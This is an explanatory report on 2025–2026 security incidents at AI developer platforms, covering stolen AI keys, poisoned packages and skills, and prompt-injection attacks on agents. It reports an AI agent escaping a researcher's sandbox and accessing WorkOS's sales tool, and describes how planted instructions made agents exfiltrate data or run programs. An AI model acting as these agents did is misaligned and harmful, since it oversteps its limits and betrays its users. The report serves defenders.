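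Attackers sometimes wait days before using a stolen key heavily. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) tracks two companies' keys that Wiz traced to a breach at one of their suppliers, which it did not name. Someone tested both keys within 30 minutes of the reported theft. For several days afterwards, the keys carried little traffic, apparently to check that they still worked. After four days, one of them carried about 800,000 calls in thirty hours, about 90% of which succeeded, before someone disabled it. An owner who watched only for large bills would have missed the theft during those first days, when disabling the key would have prevented the heavy use.

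Most of the intruders in Google's cases got in with stolen cloud credentials. Others found API keys in public code or looked for AI servers that anyone could reach. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes decoy servers that recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar Security, which discovered the campaign, linked it to an organised resale business. The attacks on decoys had no victims, but they show that criminals were already searching for AI access on a large scale months before the October breaches.

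### The companies that stored the keys

Read and McCarthy, writing for Wiz, counted at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October, and by November 3 they had added three more. One of the nine, Zeabur, is closing because of its breach. Read and McCarthy found no single flaw or supplier that connected the attacks, but wrote that all the public reports described intruders looking for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI. Wiz has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection against such attacks, but it also had unusually good evidence because it was helping at least one of the victims.

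Keys can also pass through several companies before a thief gets them. Gonzales (2026) reports in *Notion Breach Fallout* that Notion, which makes workplace software, disclosed that third-party API keys had been exposed after the breach at Fireworks AI, another of the nine. The risk extends beyond AI access. Read and McCarthy mention an allegation that someone used keys stored at Railway, a hosting company, to steal about $371,000 in cryptocurrency.

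#### OpenCode

OpenCode confirmed that an intruder reached a legacy system on the night of October 16. It emailed the affected users the next morning and told them to revoke the keys they had saved in Console. The affected users made up 1.4% of Console's users, but OpenCode has not published the total. The breach did not affect keys that users had kept on their own computers.

OpenCode says the keys "may have been exposed" but has not confirmed that anyone copied or used them. One user reported $449 in charges across an OpenAI key and an Anthropic key, and another reported a $1,700 loss. These claims are unconfirmed, but they are consistent with someone using stolen keys.

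The best-supported link between this breach and AI is that the intruder reached a store of AI keys. OpenCode also called the incident "related to a large-scale distillation attack", without explaining the connection or naming anyone. According to Read and McCarthy, OpenCode reported signs that a "swarm" of AI agents carried out the attack. OpenCode has published little of the evidence behind either claim.

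Users cannot cancel a key by deleting it from Console, because only the provider can cancel it. A spending limit in Console does not help either, since a thief can use the key directly with the provider.

#### Northflank

Northflank hosts applications and databases for other companies. On October 30 it told customers to "assume all environment variables have been decrypted" and replace every key, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026), which quotes the company's status page. Northflank later said users had reported unauthorised use of AI keys stored on its platform.

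Northflank acted quickly after Wiz alerted it at 11:43 UTC. Its engineers looked at the alert a minute later and made a first repair at 12:02. KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026) puts the first public notice at 13:40 UTC. Customers then had to replace their keys during a major outage of the platform.

AI's role in this breach was to make the stolen secrets valuable. By the end of October, Northflank had not said how the attackers got in, how many customers they affected, which AI providers' keys they used, or whether they used AI themselves. It referred customers to Wiz's report on the other October attacks, which it said listed similar network addresses. That suggests a connection, though different criminals can use the same addresses.

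#### Trigger.dev

Trigger.dev, a service for running background tasks and AI agents, disclosed on November 1 that an attacker had gained access to the environment variables of some customer organisations (Allam, 2026, *Security Disclosure*). The company said it had blocked the method and emailed the owners of the affected accounts. The notice is only a few sentences long and does not mention AI.

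Some of those variables may well have been AI keys, given what Trigger.dev's customers build. But the notice does not show that the attacker was looking for AI keys, used them, or had help from an AI agent. Wiz added the company to its list the next day and noted that Trigger.dev had not yet shared technical details.

#### WorkOS

WorkOS sells software that handles logins for other companies. In *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on November 2, it reported a breach in which someone had used an "AI-assisted offensive security framework" to get into an internal sales tool. The notice also discussed the growing use of AI agents by real attackers, so a reader would naturally have assumed that criminals were responsible.

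Four days later the company published a different explanation in *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). An AI agent had escaped a security researcher's isolated test environment and got into the tool without the researcher intending it to. The researcher came forward with technical evidence, and an outside forensics firm matched it to WorkOS's logs. The researcher also told WorkOS that they had deleted the data and shared it with nobody, but the evidence for this is mainly the researcher's word.

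The intruder in this breach was an agent, and the breach did not involve a store of AI keys. The agent copied business contacts, account histories, and summaries and excerpts of conversations with customers. WorkOS found no effect beyond its sales and support data.

A person with a simple script could have taken the same data as the agent did. WorkOS had left the tool open to the internet, and it accepted a predictable credential meant only for developers' own machines. The company had not limited how fast anyone could request records. It did not notice the first access on October 25 and discovered the problem five days later, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system.

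*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) grouped the three companies together on November 4, before WorkOS had published its explanation. "AI-linked" is a very broad label for an escaped test agent, a theft of AI keys, and a breach whose victim had not mentioned AI.

### What official advice would have changed

CISA (2026) announced the six agencies' guidance on agents on May 1, less than four weeks before LiteLLM published its master key. Much of the guidance on credentials recommends precautions that LiteLLM had apparently not taken.

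The agencies recommend that developers give each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates, and only the permissions its approved tasks require. LiteLLM's agents used a person's identity instead. This gave them too much power and would have made it harder to tell from the logs whether the agents, the account's owner or a thief had taken an action. With a separate account for the agents, LiteLLM could also have cut them off without disturbing anyone's work.

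The guidance includes a hypothetical example similar to the LiteLLM case. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only during setup. An attacker then compromises one of the agent's minor tools and gains all of the agent's privileges. The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. LiteLLM might have thought it was following that advice, because proposing a code change that a person will review is fairly harmless. The danger came from the token, which allowed much more than the job required.

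Another recommendation is to keep a register of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are actually running, and refuse any key that is not on it. This might have caught an old experiment that still had an owner's token, but not necessarily the master key. LiteLLM already knew that it had to revoke the exposed keys, but nobody finished revoking them. More guidance is unlikely to fix that problem, although a key that expired automatically would have.

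The agencies also want a person to approve high-stakes actions and organisations to monitor changes in privileges. LiteLLM's office device was a good example of human approval. But an approval rule is weak if the same stolen credential can switch it off, so companies need to keep control of the rule separate from the accounts that agents use. Better monitoring might have helped too, since the attacker was active in LiteLLM's GitHub organisation eleven days before the release.

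A customer of OpenCode or Northflank can't do most of this, because the platform decides how to store the keys. The customer can still give each platform a separate key, which makes misuse easier to trace and allows one key to be replaced without disrupting the other platforms. Setting a spending limit with the AI provider also helps because, unlike a limit in the gateway, it still applies when a thief uses the key elsewhere.

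## Malicious packages, plugins and skills

The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 spread because people installed it from an official registry. LiteLLM had a similar incident seven months earlier, after attackers broke into a security scanner the company used. Other attackers have altered an official coding assistant, published a fake connector for an email service and hijacked a popular set of build tools.

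### How outside code reaches a machine

Developers usually build programs partly from libraries, which they install from public registries such as PyPI and its JavaScript counterpart, npm. Each library can depend on others, so a developer who installs one may end up running code from dozens of strangers. Microsoft found that an attacker had taken over one maintainer's account and altered more than 140 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building agents. The altered versions added a malicious dependency whose name imitated that of a popular package.

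Code editor extensions come from a marketplace and often update themselves. An MCP server may be an ordinary npm package that the user adds to an agent's settings. In either case, new code can arrive without anyone deciding to install it. In August 2025, malware spread through the build tool Nx, and some of the people affected had no projects that used Nx. According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in the public vulnerability database OSV as *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), the Nx Console editor extension installed the newest Nx package to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to install the malware.

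Once installed, a library or extension normally has the same access to the user's files and keys as a local MCP server. An npm package can also run a script during installation, before the developer has used it. An MCP server usually also receives whatever data the agent's task involves, because the agent passes it along.

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for relevant tasks, such as formatting a company's invoices. The agent follows the instructions using its own tools and permissions, so even a skill without code can cause commands to run.

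Scanners built for code look for known malicious files, suspicious functions and connections to bad addresses. Malicious instructions written in plain English may contain none of these. The same instruction may also be harmless in one skill and harmful in another. A backup tool, for example, has good reason to collect a user's files. The scanner would have to judge what the skill's author intended, which probably requires another AI model, and that model can make mistakes too.

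Attackers have also put plain-language instructions in other kinds of software. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, describes two altered versions of the Trivy scanner's editor extension, uploaded in February 2026, with hidden prompts meant to make developers' AI coding tools collect data. The prompts were not in the extension's public source code, so reviewing that code would not have revealed them. A few weeks later, attackers used the Trivy scanner itself to reach LiteLLM.

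### LiteLLM in March 2026

Trivy is an open-source program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many developers run it automatically in their release pipelines, where it can access the credentials for publishing their software.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when intruders exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated workflows and took a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed the intrusion on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On March 19 the attackers used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub's pipelines, so a pipeline that had requested the same version for years now received the attackers' code. The normal scan still ran after the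 malware, so the results looked the same as usual.

Aqua Security says its team contained the attack about three hours later. But according to its own list of exposure times, the altered component remained dangerous until 05:40 UTC the next morning, about twelve hours after the attack began. The attackers returned on March 22 and published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a registry of container images. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned anyone who had downloaded the affected Trivy images between March 19 and early March 23.

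LiteLLM's pipeline installed the compromised Trivy automatically, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). On March 24 the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the company's release process. The malware searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a server that LiteLLM did not control. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the upload to a token exposed through Trivy. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), written during the investigation, names Trivy as the suspected origin. This is a confirmed breach because LiteLLM has acknowledged the unauthorised releases.

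LiteLLM said the malicious packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI runs the registry and counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000 downloads of all versions combined.

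PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Callum McMahon, one of the people who reported the malware, used Claude to confirm what he had found and decide what to do about it (Willison, 2026, *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*).

The number of organisations that lost credentials is much harder to establish. The widely repeated figure of 2,500 comes from the security firm CloudSEK, which reconstructed which organisations were exposed but did not confirm a theft at each one. Download counts aren't a reliable measure either, because one company's automated systems can download the same package many times in a day.

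Attackers can also use stolen credentials to launch further attacks, because some belong to people who publish other software. The Trivy compromise let the attackers publish malicious versions of two Python packages, LiteLLM and telnyx. TeamPCP, the group behind the campaign, used this method repeatedly. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) reports that TeamPCP claimed in May to have compromised at least 3,800 of GitHub's own code repositories, after a GitHub developer installed an extension containing the group's malware. TeamPCP also offered a $1,000 prize for the largest supply-chain attack using its published code, scored by how often people downloaded the compromised packages.

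On August 26, 2026, Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that police allege both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP. Investigators estimate that the group compromised more than 1,000 organisations and exposed more than 500,000 credentials, figures that cover the whole campaign and not just LiteLLM. *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026) reports that the police had been working with the FBI since April, after security companies gave them information. The arrests may not end the attacks. Austin Larsen, a Google analyst, described TeamPCP as a community of individually skilled people rather than a single organised crew.

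### Amazon Q in July 2025

Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from AWS, has an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* reports that an outsider added data-wiping code to the extension's public repository on July 13, 2025, when the extension had nearly one million installs. The added code included a prompt, so the attacker apparently wanted the assistant itself to wipe the data.

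AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the compromise to a GitHub token with overly broad permissions in the extension's build system. The attacker used the token to change the code, and the automated release process included the change in version 1.84.0. Because Amazon delivered the malicious code in a genuine update, the attacker didn't need to break into the Visual Studio Code marketplace.

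AWS inspected the code and found that a syntax error had kept it from running, so it made no changes to any service or customer's system. The breach of Amazon's repository was confirmed, but there was no known harm to customers, and the attacker's mistake is the only thing known to have protected them.

AWS's bulletin gives no release date for version 1.84.0. The malicious version was available for at most ten days before AWS published the bulletin on July 23, and copies stayed installed until users updated.

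The original bulletin credited security researchers with reporting the problem and described an attempted change that "did not affect any production services or end-users". AWS revised the text two days later to acknowledge that it had distributed the malicious code. BeyondMachines, a security news site, reports that the attacker contacted the news outlet 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater". If so, the public learned of this attack partly because the attacker wanted publicity.

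### The postmark-mcp package in September 2025

Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, offers an MCP server so that agents can use it. Someone else copied that server's code and published it on npm as "postmark-mcp". Postmark says it had never published its server there and had nothing to do with the package.

The copy worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 came out on September 17, 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025), and from then on the package secretly sent the developer a copy of every email that passed through it. The security company Koi noticed the change because its software tracks how packages behave from one version to the next. Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. The deletion protected only new users, because existing installations kept copying mail.

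OSV recorded the package as malicious in *Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025) on September 26, nine days after the altered version was released. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, while Paubox, which sells secure email, reported 1,643 over the package's whole life. If both figures are right, nearly all the downloads came in a single week, which is hard to reconcile with Koi's description of a tool that hundreds of teams had come to rely on. Koi itself describes its estimates of affected organisations and stolen emails as guesses.

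No organisation has publicly acknowledged losing email this way, so the case is closer to an exploited vulnerability than to a confirmed breach. The malicious behaviour is well established because Koi, Postmark and the OSV record all describe the same hidden copying.

Koi argues that MCP servers are more dangerous than ordinary packages because an agent will use them hundreds of times without noticing anything wrong. But an email library with the same added line would have leaked the same messages, and an ordinary program using it to send invoices would not have detected the leak either. AI probably makes a difference by changing what people install, since an agent that handles someone's whole mailbox sends more varied and more private mail than a program that sends invoices.

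### The Nx packages in August 2025

Nx helps developers manage large codebases and has about six million installs a week. On August 21, 2025, its maintainers added an automated check that could run an outsider's text as a command. Someone pointed out the flaw publicly that evening, and the team removed the check the next day. However, older branches of the code still contained it, and on August 24 an attacker used one to steal the token for publishing Nx on npm.

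The malicious versions appeared two days later. The main package was available for four hours, but two smaller packages stayed up until the following morning, almost twelve hours after their release, according to the timeline in OSV's entry. Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own review of the incident, gives four hours for all the malicious versions. Users reported the problem on GitHub after about two hours. The team noticed nearly an hour and a half later, by which time a user had also reported it directly to npm. npm removed the main package 50 minutes after that report.

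The malware collected credentials from victims' computers and posted them in public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts, where anyone could find and use them. BeyondMachines reports that researchers at Wiz found more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of working cloud and npm credentials, and about 20,000 leaked files. Someone later appears to have used the stolen tokens to make private repositories public. This is a confirmed breach, and its harm to users is better documented than in the other three cases.

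In this case, the malware also tried to use the victims' own AI tools. If it found a command-line assistant such as Claude or Gemini, it prompted the assistant to search the computer for text files that might hold settings and list them.

This new technique probably mattered less than the headlines about AI-powered malware suggest. An ordinary script can search a disk for the same files, and the malware also had its own code for collecting credentials. Strumpflohner writes only that the malware "attempted" to use the AI tools, and the maintainers have not published how often that worked. Using an AI assistant for the search may have made the malware harder to spot, because the suspicious part was a written request carried out by a program the user trusted.

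### How many skills are malicious?

Estimates of how common malicious skills are depend heavily on what a study counts as malicious. Yi Liu and colleagues published two large studies of skill marketplaces in early 2026. For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, they analysed 31,132 of the 42,447 skills they collected from two marketplaces, using conventional code analysis and a language model that classified the text. They found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills they analysed, and 5.2% had serious patterns that, in their view, strongly suggested malicious intent.

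*Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* started with 98,380 skills from two community registries and counted a skill as malicious only after verifying its behaviour. It confirmed 157, or about 0.16%. The earlier rate is more than thirty times higher, and most of the gap probably comes from the stricter test used here. A skill that reads a password and sends it to a server looks suspicious, but it may be a legitimate skill for logging in to that server.

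The lower figure is the better estimate of how many skills are provably malicious, though it misses any that showed no malicious behavior while the researchers were observing them. A single actor was responsible for 54.1% of the confirmed cases, roughly doubling the rate. A user's chance of installing a malicious skill depends on how many people download each one, so neither percentage measures it.

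### Which precautions would have worked?

The table gives a rough judgement of whether three common precautions would have protected people already using the software when the attack began. It includes the October 2026 release of LiteLLM for comparison.

| Attack | Pinning an exact copy | Waiting three days to install | Checking that the official pipeline built it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy, March 2026 | Yes | Only for the new versions | Not reliably |
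| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not possible at the time |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon Q | Yes | Unclear | No |
| postmark-mcp | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Nx | Yes | Yes | Yes |

#### Pinned versions

Pinning means telling the installer to use a specific version instead of the newest one. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs during the March attack were unpinned. LiteLLM's official container image pinned its components, and customers who ran it were safe. However, the company had not pinned the scanner in its own pipeline.

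Pinning only a version number may not be enough to keep out malicious code. Trivy's users thought they had pinned a version, but a version label on GitHub can be moved to different code. Aqua Security now tells users to pin the full hash, a fingerprint calculated from the code itself that can't be moved in this way. PyPI recommends lock files, which record the hash of every package an application uses.

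Pinning a version does not protect a new user who picks the malicious one. It also keeps old flaws in place until somebody updates, and every update brings back the risk of installing a malicious version.

#### Delayed installation

PyPI also recommends that developers wait a few days, for example three, before installing anything new. A delay would have been very effective against the attacks on LiteLLM and Nx, because users and researchers exposed them within hours. The malicious Trivy release never got into Aqua Security's commercial product, whose version of Trivy deliberately lags behind the open-source one and goes through a security review.

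Waiting works less well against an attacker who can stay unnoticed for longer. A three-day wait would probably not have protected a user of postmark-mcp. It also would not have helped with Trivy's redirected labels, since they were for versions that were months or years old. Waiting can also delay urgent security fixes, although some update tools exempt them.

Delays depend partly on other people installing the software first and being harmed by it. But security companies also scan new releases themselves, as Koi did with postmark-mcp, and a delay gives them time to finish.

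#### Registry review

Public registries generally publish first and investigate afterwards. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies on outside researchers to report malware. It can quarantine a package automatically when enough trusted reporters flag it, as it did with telnyx. The malicious telnyx release was still available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than LiteLLM's, because nobody reported it for the first hour and three quarters and the quarantine took almost two more hours.

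A review before publication would catch some crude attacks, but reviewers would have approved 15 harmless versions of postmark-mcp. They would have had to examine every update as closely as the first version, and the written instructions in skills as closely as the code.

#### Signing and provenance

A digital signature shows that a file was signed with a particular key and has not changed since. Provenance is a related record of where and how a package was built. Both work well for detecting a thief who has a publishing token but no access to the release pipeline. The malicious Nx packages had no provenance record, so the maintainers knew the packages had not come from their pipeline. npm installed them anyway because it does not require the record. Nx Console now checks for provenance.

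Neither helps when the attacker controls the pipeline, as happened to LiteLLM in October. A pipeline signs whatever it builds, so a signature on the malicious release would have been valid. The same is true of Amazon Q, where Amazon's own process built the malicious version. A signature on postmark-mcp would have correctly identified the developer, who was the attacker.

Some marks of authenticity are even weaker. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered versions of Trivy. Aqua Security thinks the attackers may have deliberately locked those releases after changing them. If so, the badge meant only that nobody could change the malicious code afterward.

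After they were attacked, Nx and LiteLLM both moved to Trusted Publishers, a system that lets an approved pipeline publish to the registry with a short-lived token. This would have made the tokens stolen from them far less useful. It also makes the pipeline a more attractive target, and LiteLLM's attacker targeted one in October. Nx now also requires a person to confirm each release with a second factor, which someone with only a stolen token can't supply.

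## Hidden instructions in content that agents read

Agents read email, bug reports, web pages and shared documents, and strangers can add text to all of these. An attacker can therefore put instructions in front of someone else's agent without publishing a package or a skill and waiting for people to install it. Most public cases of this kind of prompt injection are demonstrations by researchers. The main exception is an unauthorised release of the coding tool Cline in February 2026, though the evidence that prompt injection was involved is circumstantial.

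### How a model mistakes data for instructions

When a user asks an agent to summarise an email, the agent's software combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the email into a single text. It passes this text to the model as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The software can add a label marking the email as only material to summarise, but the label is also part of that sequence. Models learn in training to give some parts of their input more weight than others, which makes them less likely to obey instructions in the email, but they still might.

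Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after an older attack called SQL injection. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Nobody has found an equally dependable way to separate instructions from data for a language model.

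People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the person using a model persuades it to break its rules. In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Willison worries that developers who confuse the two will ignore prompt injection because they think the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer from somebody else's chatbot.

The planted text may be invisible to people. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a demonstration against Google's coding tool Antigravity in which the security company PromptArmor hid instructions on a web page in type one pixel high. The instructions can also be in plain view if an agent is the first to read them, as may happen with a new bug report.

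Models also don't respond the same way every time, so an attack that fails once may work on the next attempt. This makes attacks less reliable, but it also means a company can't conclude much from one test in which its agent resisted an attack.

### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. The agent can access private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can send information out.

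Suppose an office manager uses an agent that can read incoming mail, open the folder of staff records and send replies. The manager asks only for help with the catering, but a caterer's quote arrives containing an instruction in white text to send everyone's home address. If the model follows that instruction, it looks up the addresses and includes them in its reply.

Taking away any one of the three abilities prevents the theft:

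- **Private data:** If the agent can't open the staff folder, it has no addresses to send. The mailbox may contain private messages too, so the manager would have to give the agent a separate mailbox just for quotes.
- **Untrusted content:** If the agent handles only mail written by colleagues, the model never sees the caterer's line. This protection fails if a colleague forwards the quote.
- **A way out:** If the agent can't send anything, the addresses stay in the company. It might still put them in a draft, so the manager would have to read each draft before sending it.

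The last ability, sending data out, is harder to remove than it sounds. An agent that can open a web address or display an image from the internet can include data in the address it requests, and the website's owner can read that data in the site's logs. A link that the user clicks can carry data out in the same way.

These conditions apply only to theft. An agent that can't send anything out might still delete files or give the manager a misleading summary. Many useful agents need all three abilities, so removing one often prevents the agent from doing part of its job. Willison blames MCP in particular for encouraging people to combine tools from different sources, which can easily give an agent all three abilities without the user noticing.

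### Demonstrations against Copilot and Rovo

Willison lists more than a dozen AI products that researchers had shown to be vulnerable to this kind of theft by June 2025, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities, usually by closing the route through which the data left. Such a fix stops the particular attack but doesn't make the model any harder to deceive.

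One example is EchoLeak, an attack demonstrated against Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Copilot answers questions by retrieving material from an organisation's mail and files, so an outsider's email can end up in the same input as confidential documents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the attack could expose any data in Copilot's input and required no specific action from the victim. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that it bypassed Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injection, and then the feature that removes links from Copilot's answers.

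Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, before Aim Labs published its findings. Microsoft said attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Outsiders can't check that statement, but no victim is known.

Two separate demonstrations in 2026 involved Atlassian's assistant Rovo. Rovo searches Jira, where companies track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. It can also reach other products a company has connected.

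PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who uploads a document with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo does so, but also adds the contents of tickets and documents to a web address belonging to the attacker and opens that address. It doesn't ask for approval, and a user who later returns to the chat sees only the suggested ticket changes. PromptArmor calls this "zero-click", which slightly overstates it, since the user has to upload the document and make a request.

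PromptArmor found that the attack still worked when administrators had turned off Rovo's web search, because Rovo kept a separate tool that opens web addresses. An administrator could reasonably have thought that turning off web search would stop data from getting out.

Varonis, another security firm, used a link that opened Rovo with the attacker's instructions already filled in. A signed-in user had to click it once. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the test retrieved a private API key from Confluence, and that Varonis also tried the technique on Jira and on connected Microsoft SharePoint files and Outlook mail. Atlassian fixed the flaw on July 8 and paid a $6,000 reward.

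Atlassian's response to PromptArmor was much less satisfactory. PromptArmor reported its attack on May 23, and two days later Atlassian thanked it and gave it a case number. PromptArmor followed up twice, heard nothing more and published on August 5, when it said Rovo was still vulnerable. The Hacker News could not confirm a fix as of August 8. Neither firm reported that its technique had been used against a real organisation. Both attacks could reach only what the deceived user was already allowed to see, but that may be nearly everything in a company that gives most employees access to most documents.

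### Demonstrations against GitHub and Supabase

Microsoft and Atlassian each controlled a whole product, so they could themselves block the route through which data leaked. Responsibility is less clear when a user connects one company's agent to another company's service.

GitHub's official MCP server gives an agent all three of Willison's conditions in one tool. The agent can read bug reports in public repositories, where anyone can write them, and open the user's private repositories. It can also create pull requests that other people can read. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated that a planted bug report could lead an agent to publish private information this way, though no victims are known. Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server, because the server was doing what the user's token allowed.

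The user could have prevented it, though, by giving the agent a token that worked only for the public repository. The agent would still have tried to follow the planted report's instructions, but it could not have accessed the private repositories.

A few weeks later, researchers at General Analysis demonstrated a similar attack involving Supabase, a database service. The target was a developer who uses a coding agent to look through customers' support tickets. The agent had a key that bypassed the database's usual restrictions on who could read what. Instructions planted in a ticket made the agent copy secret tokens from another part of the database into the ticket, where the attacker, posing as a customer, could read them. This attack also had no known victim.

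Supabase recommended read-only connections and advised against connecting agents to live customer data. A read-only connection would have blocked this attack, because the agent could not have written the secrets into the ticket. It would not have protected the secrets if the agent could also send email or open web addresses. Keeping the agent away from live data is the stronger protection, but developers may not do it, because the problems customers report often involve live data.

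### Forged error reports at real companies

Sentry collects error reports from websites and other software. A website has to include a public key in its code so that visitors' browsers can send reports. The key can only submit reports, not read them, so people have generally considered it safe to publish. However, anyone can copy it and submit a fake error.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how Tenet forged Sentry error reports containing what looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with open errors, the agent fetched the forged report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the program the report recommended. The program ran with the developer's permissions, so it could access cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

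Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose keys it considered exposed. These organisations could receive a forged report, but an attack also needs a developer who has connected an agent to Sentry and lets it run programs, so not all of them are necessarily vulnerable.

Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. It added a filter that blocks one specific piece of text from Tenet's test, but this won't stop an attacker who writes something different. The underlying cause is hard to fix because Sentry's service has to accept reports from strangers' browsers and can't easily tell a real crash from an invented one.

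It's harder to say whether anyone was harmed. Tenet writes that more than 100 agents acted on its forged errors "in controlled testing", but it also says it confirmed this at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026) reports that assistants at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's test code. If that is right, at least part of the test ran on other people's computers, and "demonstration" is a loose term for it.

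Nutrient's *Emerging threats* (2026) describes forged alerts that appeared in the document-software company's Sentry account on June 3, 2026, the same day Tenet reported its findings to Sentry. An engineer found one of the alerts odd and searched for it online but found nothing. The engineer's coding agent refused to run the program the alert recommended and warned that the program's name imitated that of a genuine Sentry package. Nutrient's security team then examined the program without running it and found that it would have sent out all the environment variables it could read.

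Nutrient treated this as a criminal attack. The program's traffic carried a label that named Tenet and called the activity a security scan, which Nutrient took to be a disguise. But HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code* says Tenet's own test program used the same "security scan" wording, and both programs checked the sizes of similar configuration files.

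The sender may therefore have been Tenet. A criminal could have copied the label, but Tenet didn't publish its findings until six days later, which makes copying less likely. However, HEAL Security's article says the test program sent back limited information about what was exposed, while Nutrient says the program it examined sent the full contents of the environment variables. Neither account settles who sent the alerts.

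OSV's *MAL-2026-5563* (2026) lists another package, with a very similar name, as a tool for harvesting credentials, and it doesn't identify the package's author either. A program that collects credentials can look the same whether a researcher or a criminal wrote it, and a company that finds one running would have to replace its credentials in both cases.

### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installs. On December 21, 2025, its developers added an automated workflow on GitHub in which Claude read each new bug report and wrote a first response. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by filing a report, and that Claude could run commands on the machine running the workflow.

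The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger within days. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes a test on a private copy of the repository in which instructions in a report's title got Claude to run an outside program in every attempt.

That alone would not have been enough to publish software as Cline, because the workflow had only limited permissions on GitHub and no access to the publishing tokens. But the workflow shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs keep for reuse, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who controlled the first workflow could leave altered files in the cache, and the nightly job would later run them. The nightly job had the tokens, which could publish normal releases as well as test versions.

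Khan reported the problem on January 1, 2026, and tried several more times to reach the company by email and direct message. Cline did nothing until Khan published the details on February 9, then removed the vulnerable workflows within about half an hour. It also began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one.

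Cline received at least one more warning. On February 10 an anonymous person emailed Khan that they had working Cline credentials for npm and for a registry of editor extensions. Khan passed this on, and the next day Cline replied that it had revoked every previously issued token, which turned out to be untrue.

On February 17 someone used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. That version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Cline has acknowledged the release, so this is a confirmed breach.

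The added software was an agent that can act across someone's computer, and the people who installed it had not chosen to give it that access. Cline calls the software legitimate and says it posed no security risk, but public source code doesn't make such an agent harmless. The attacker could have done far worse, though, and Cline found no sign of stolen user data.

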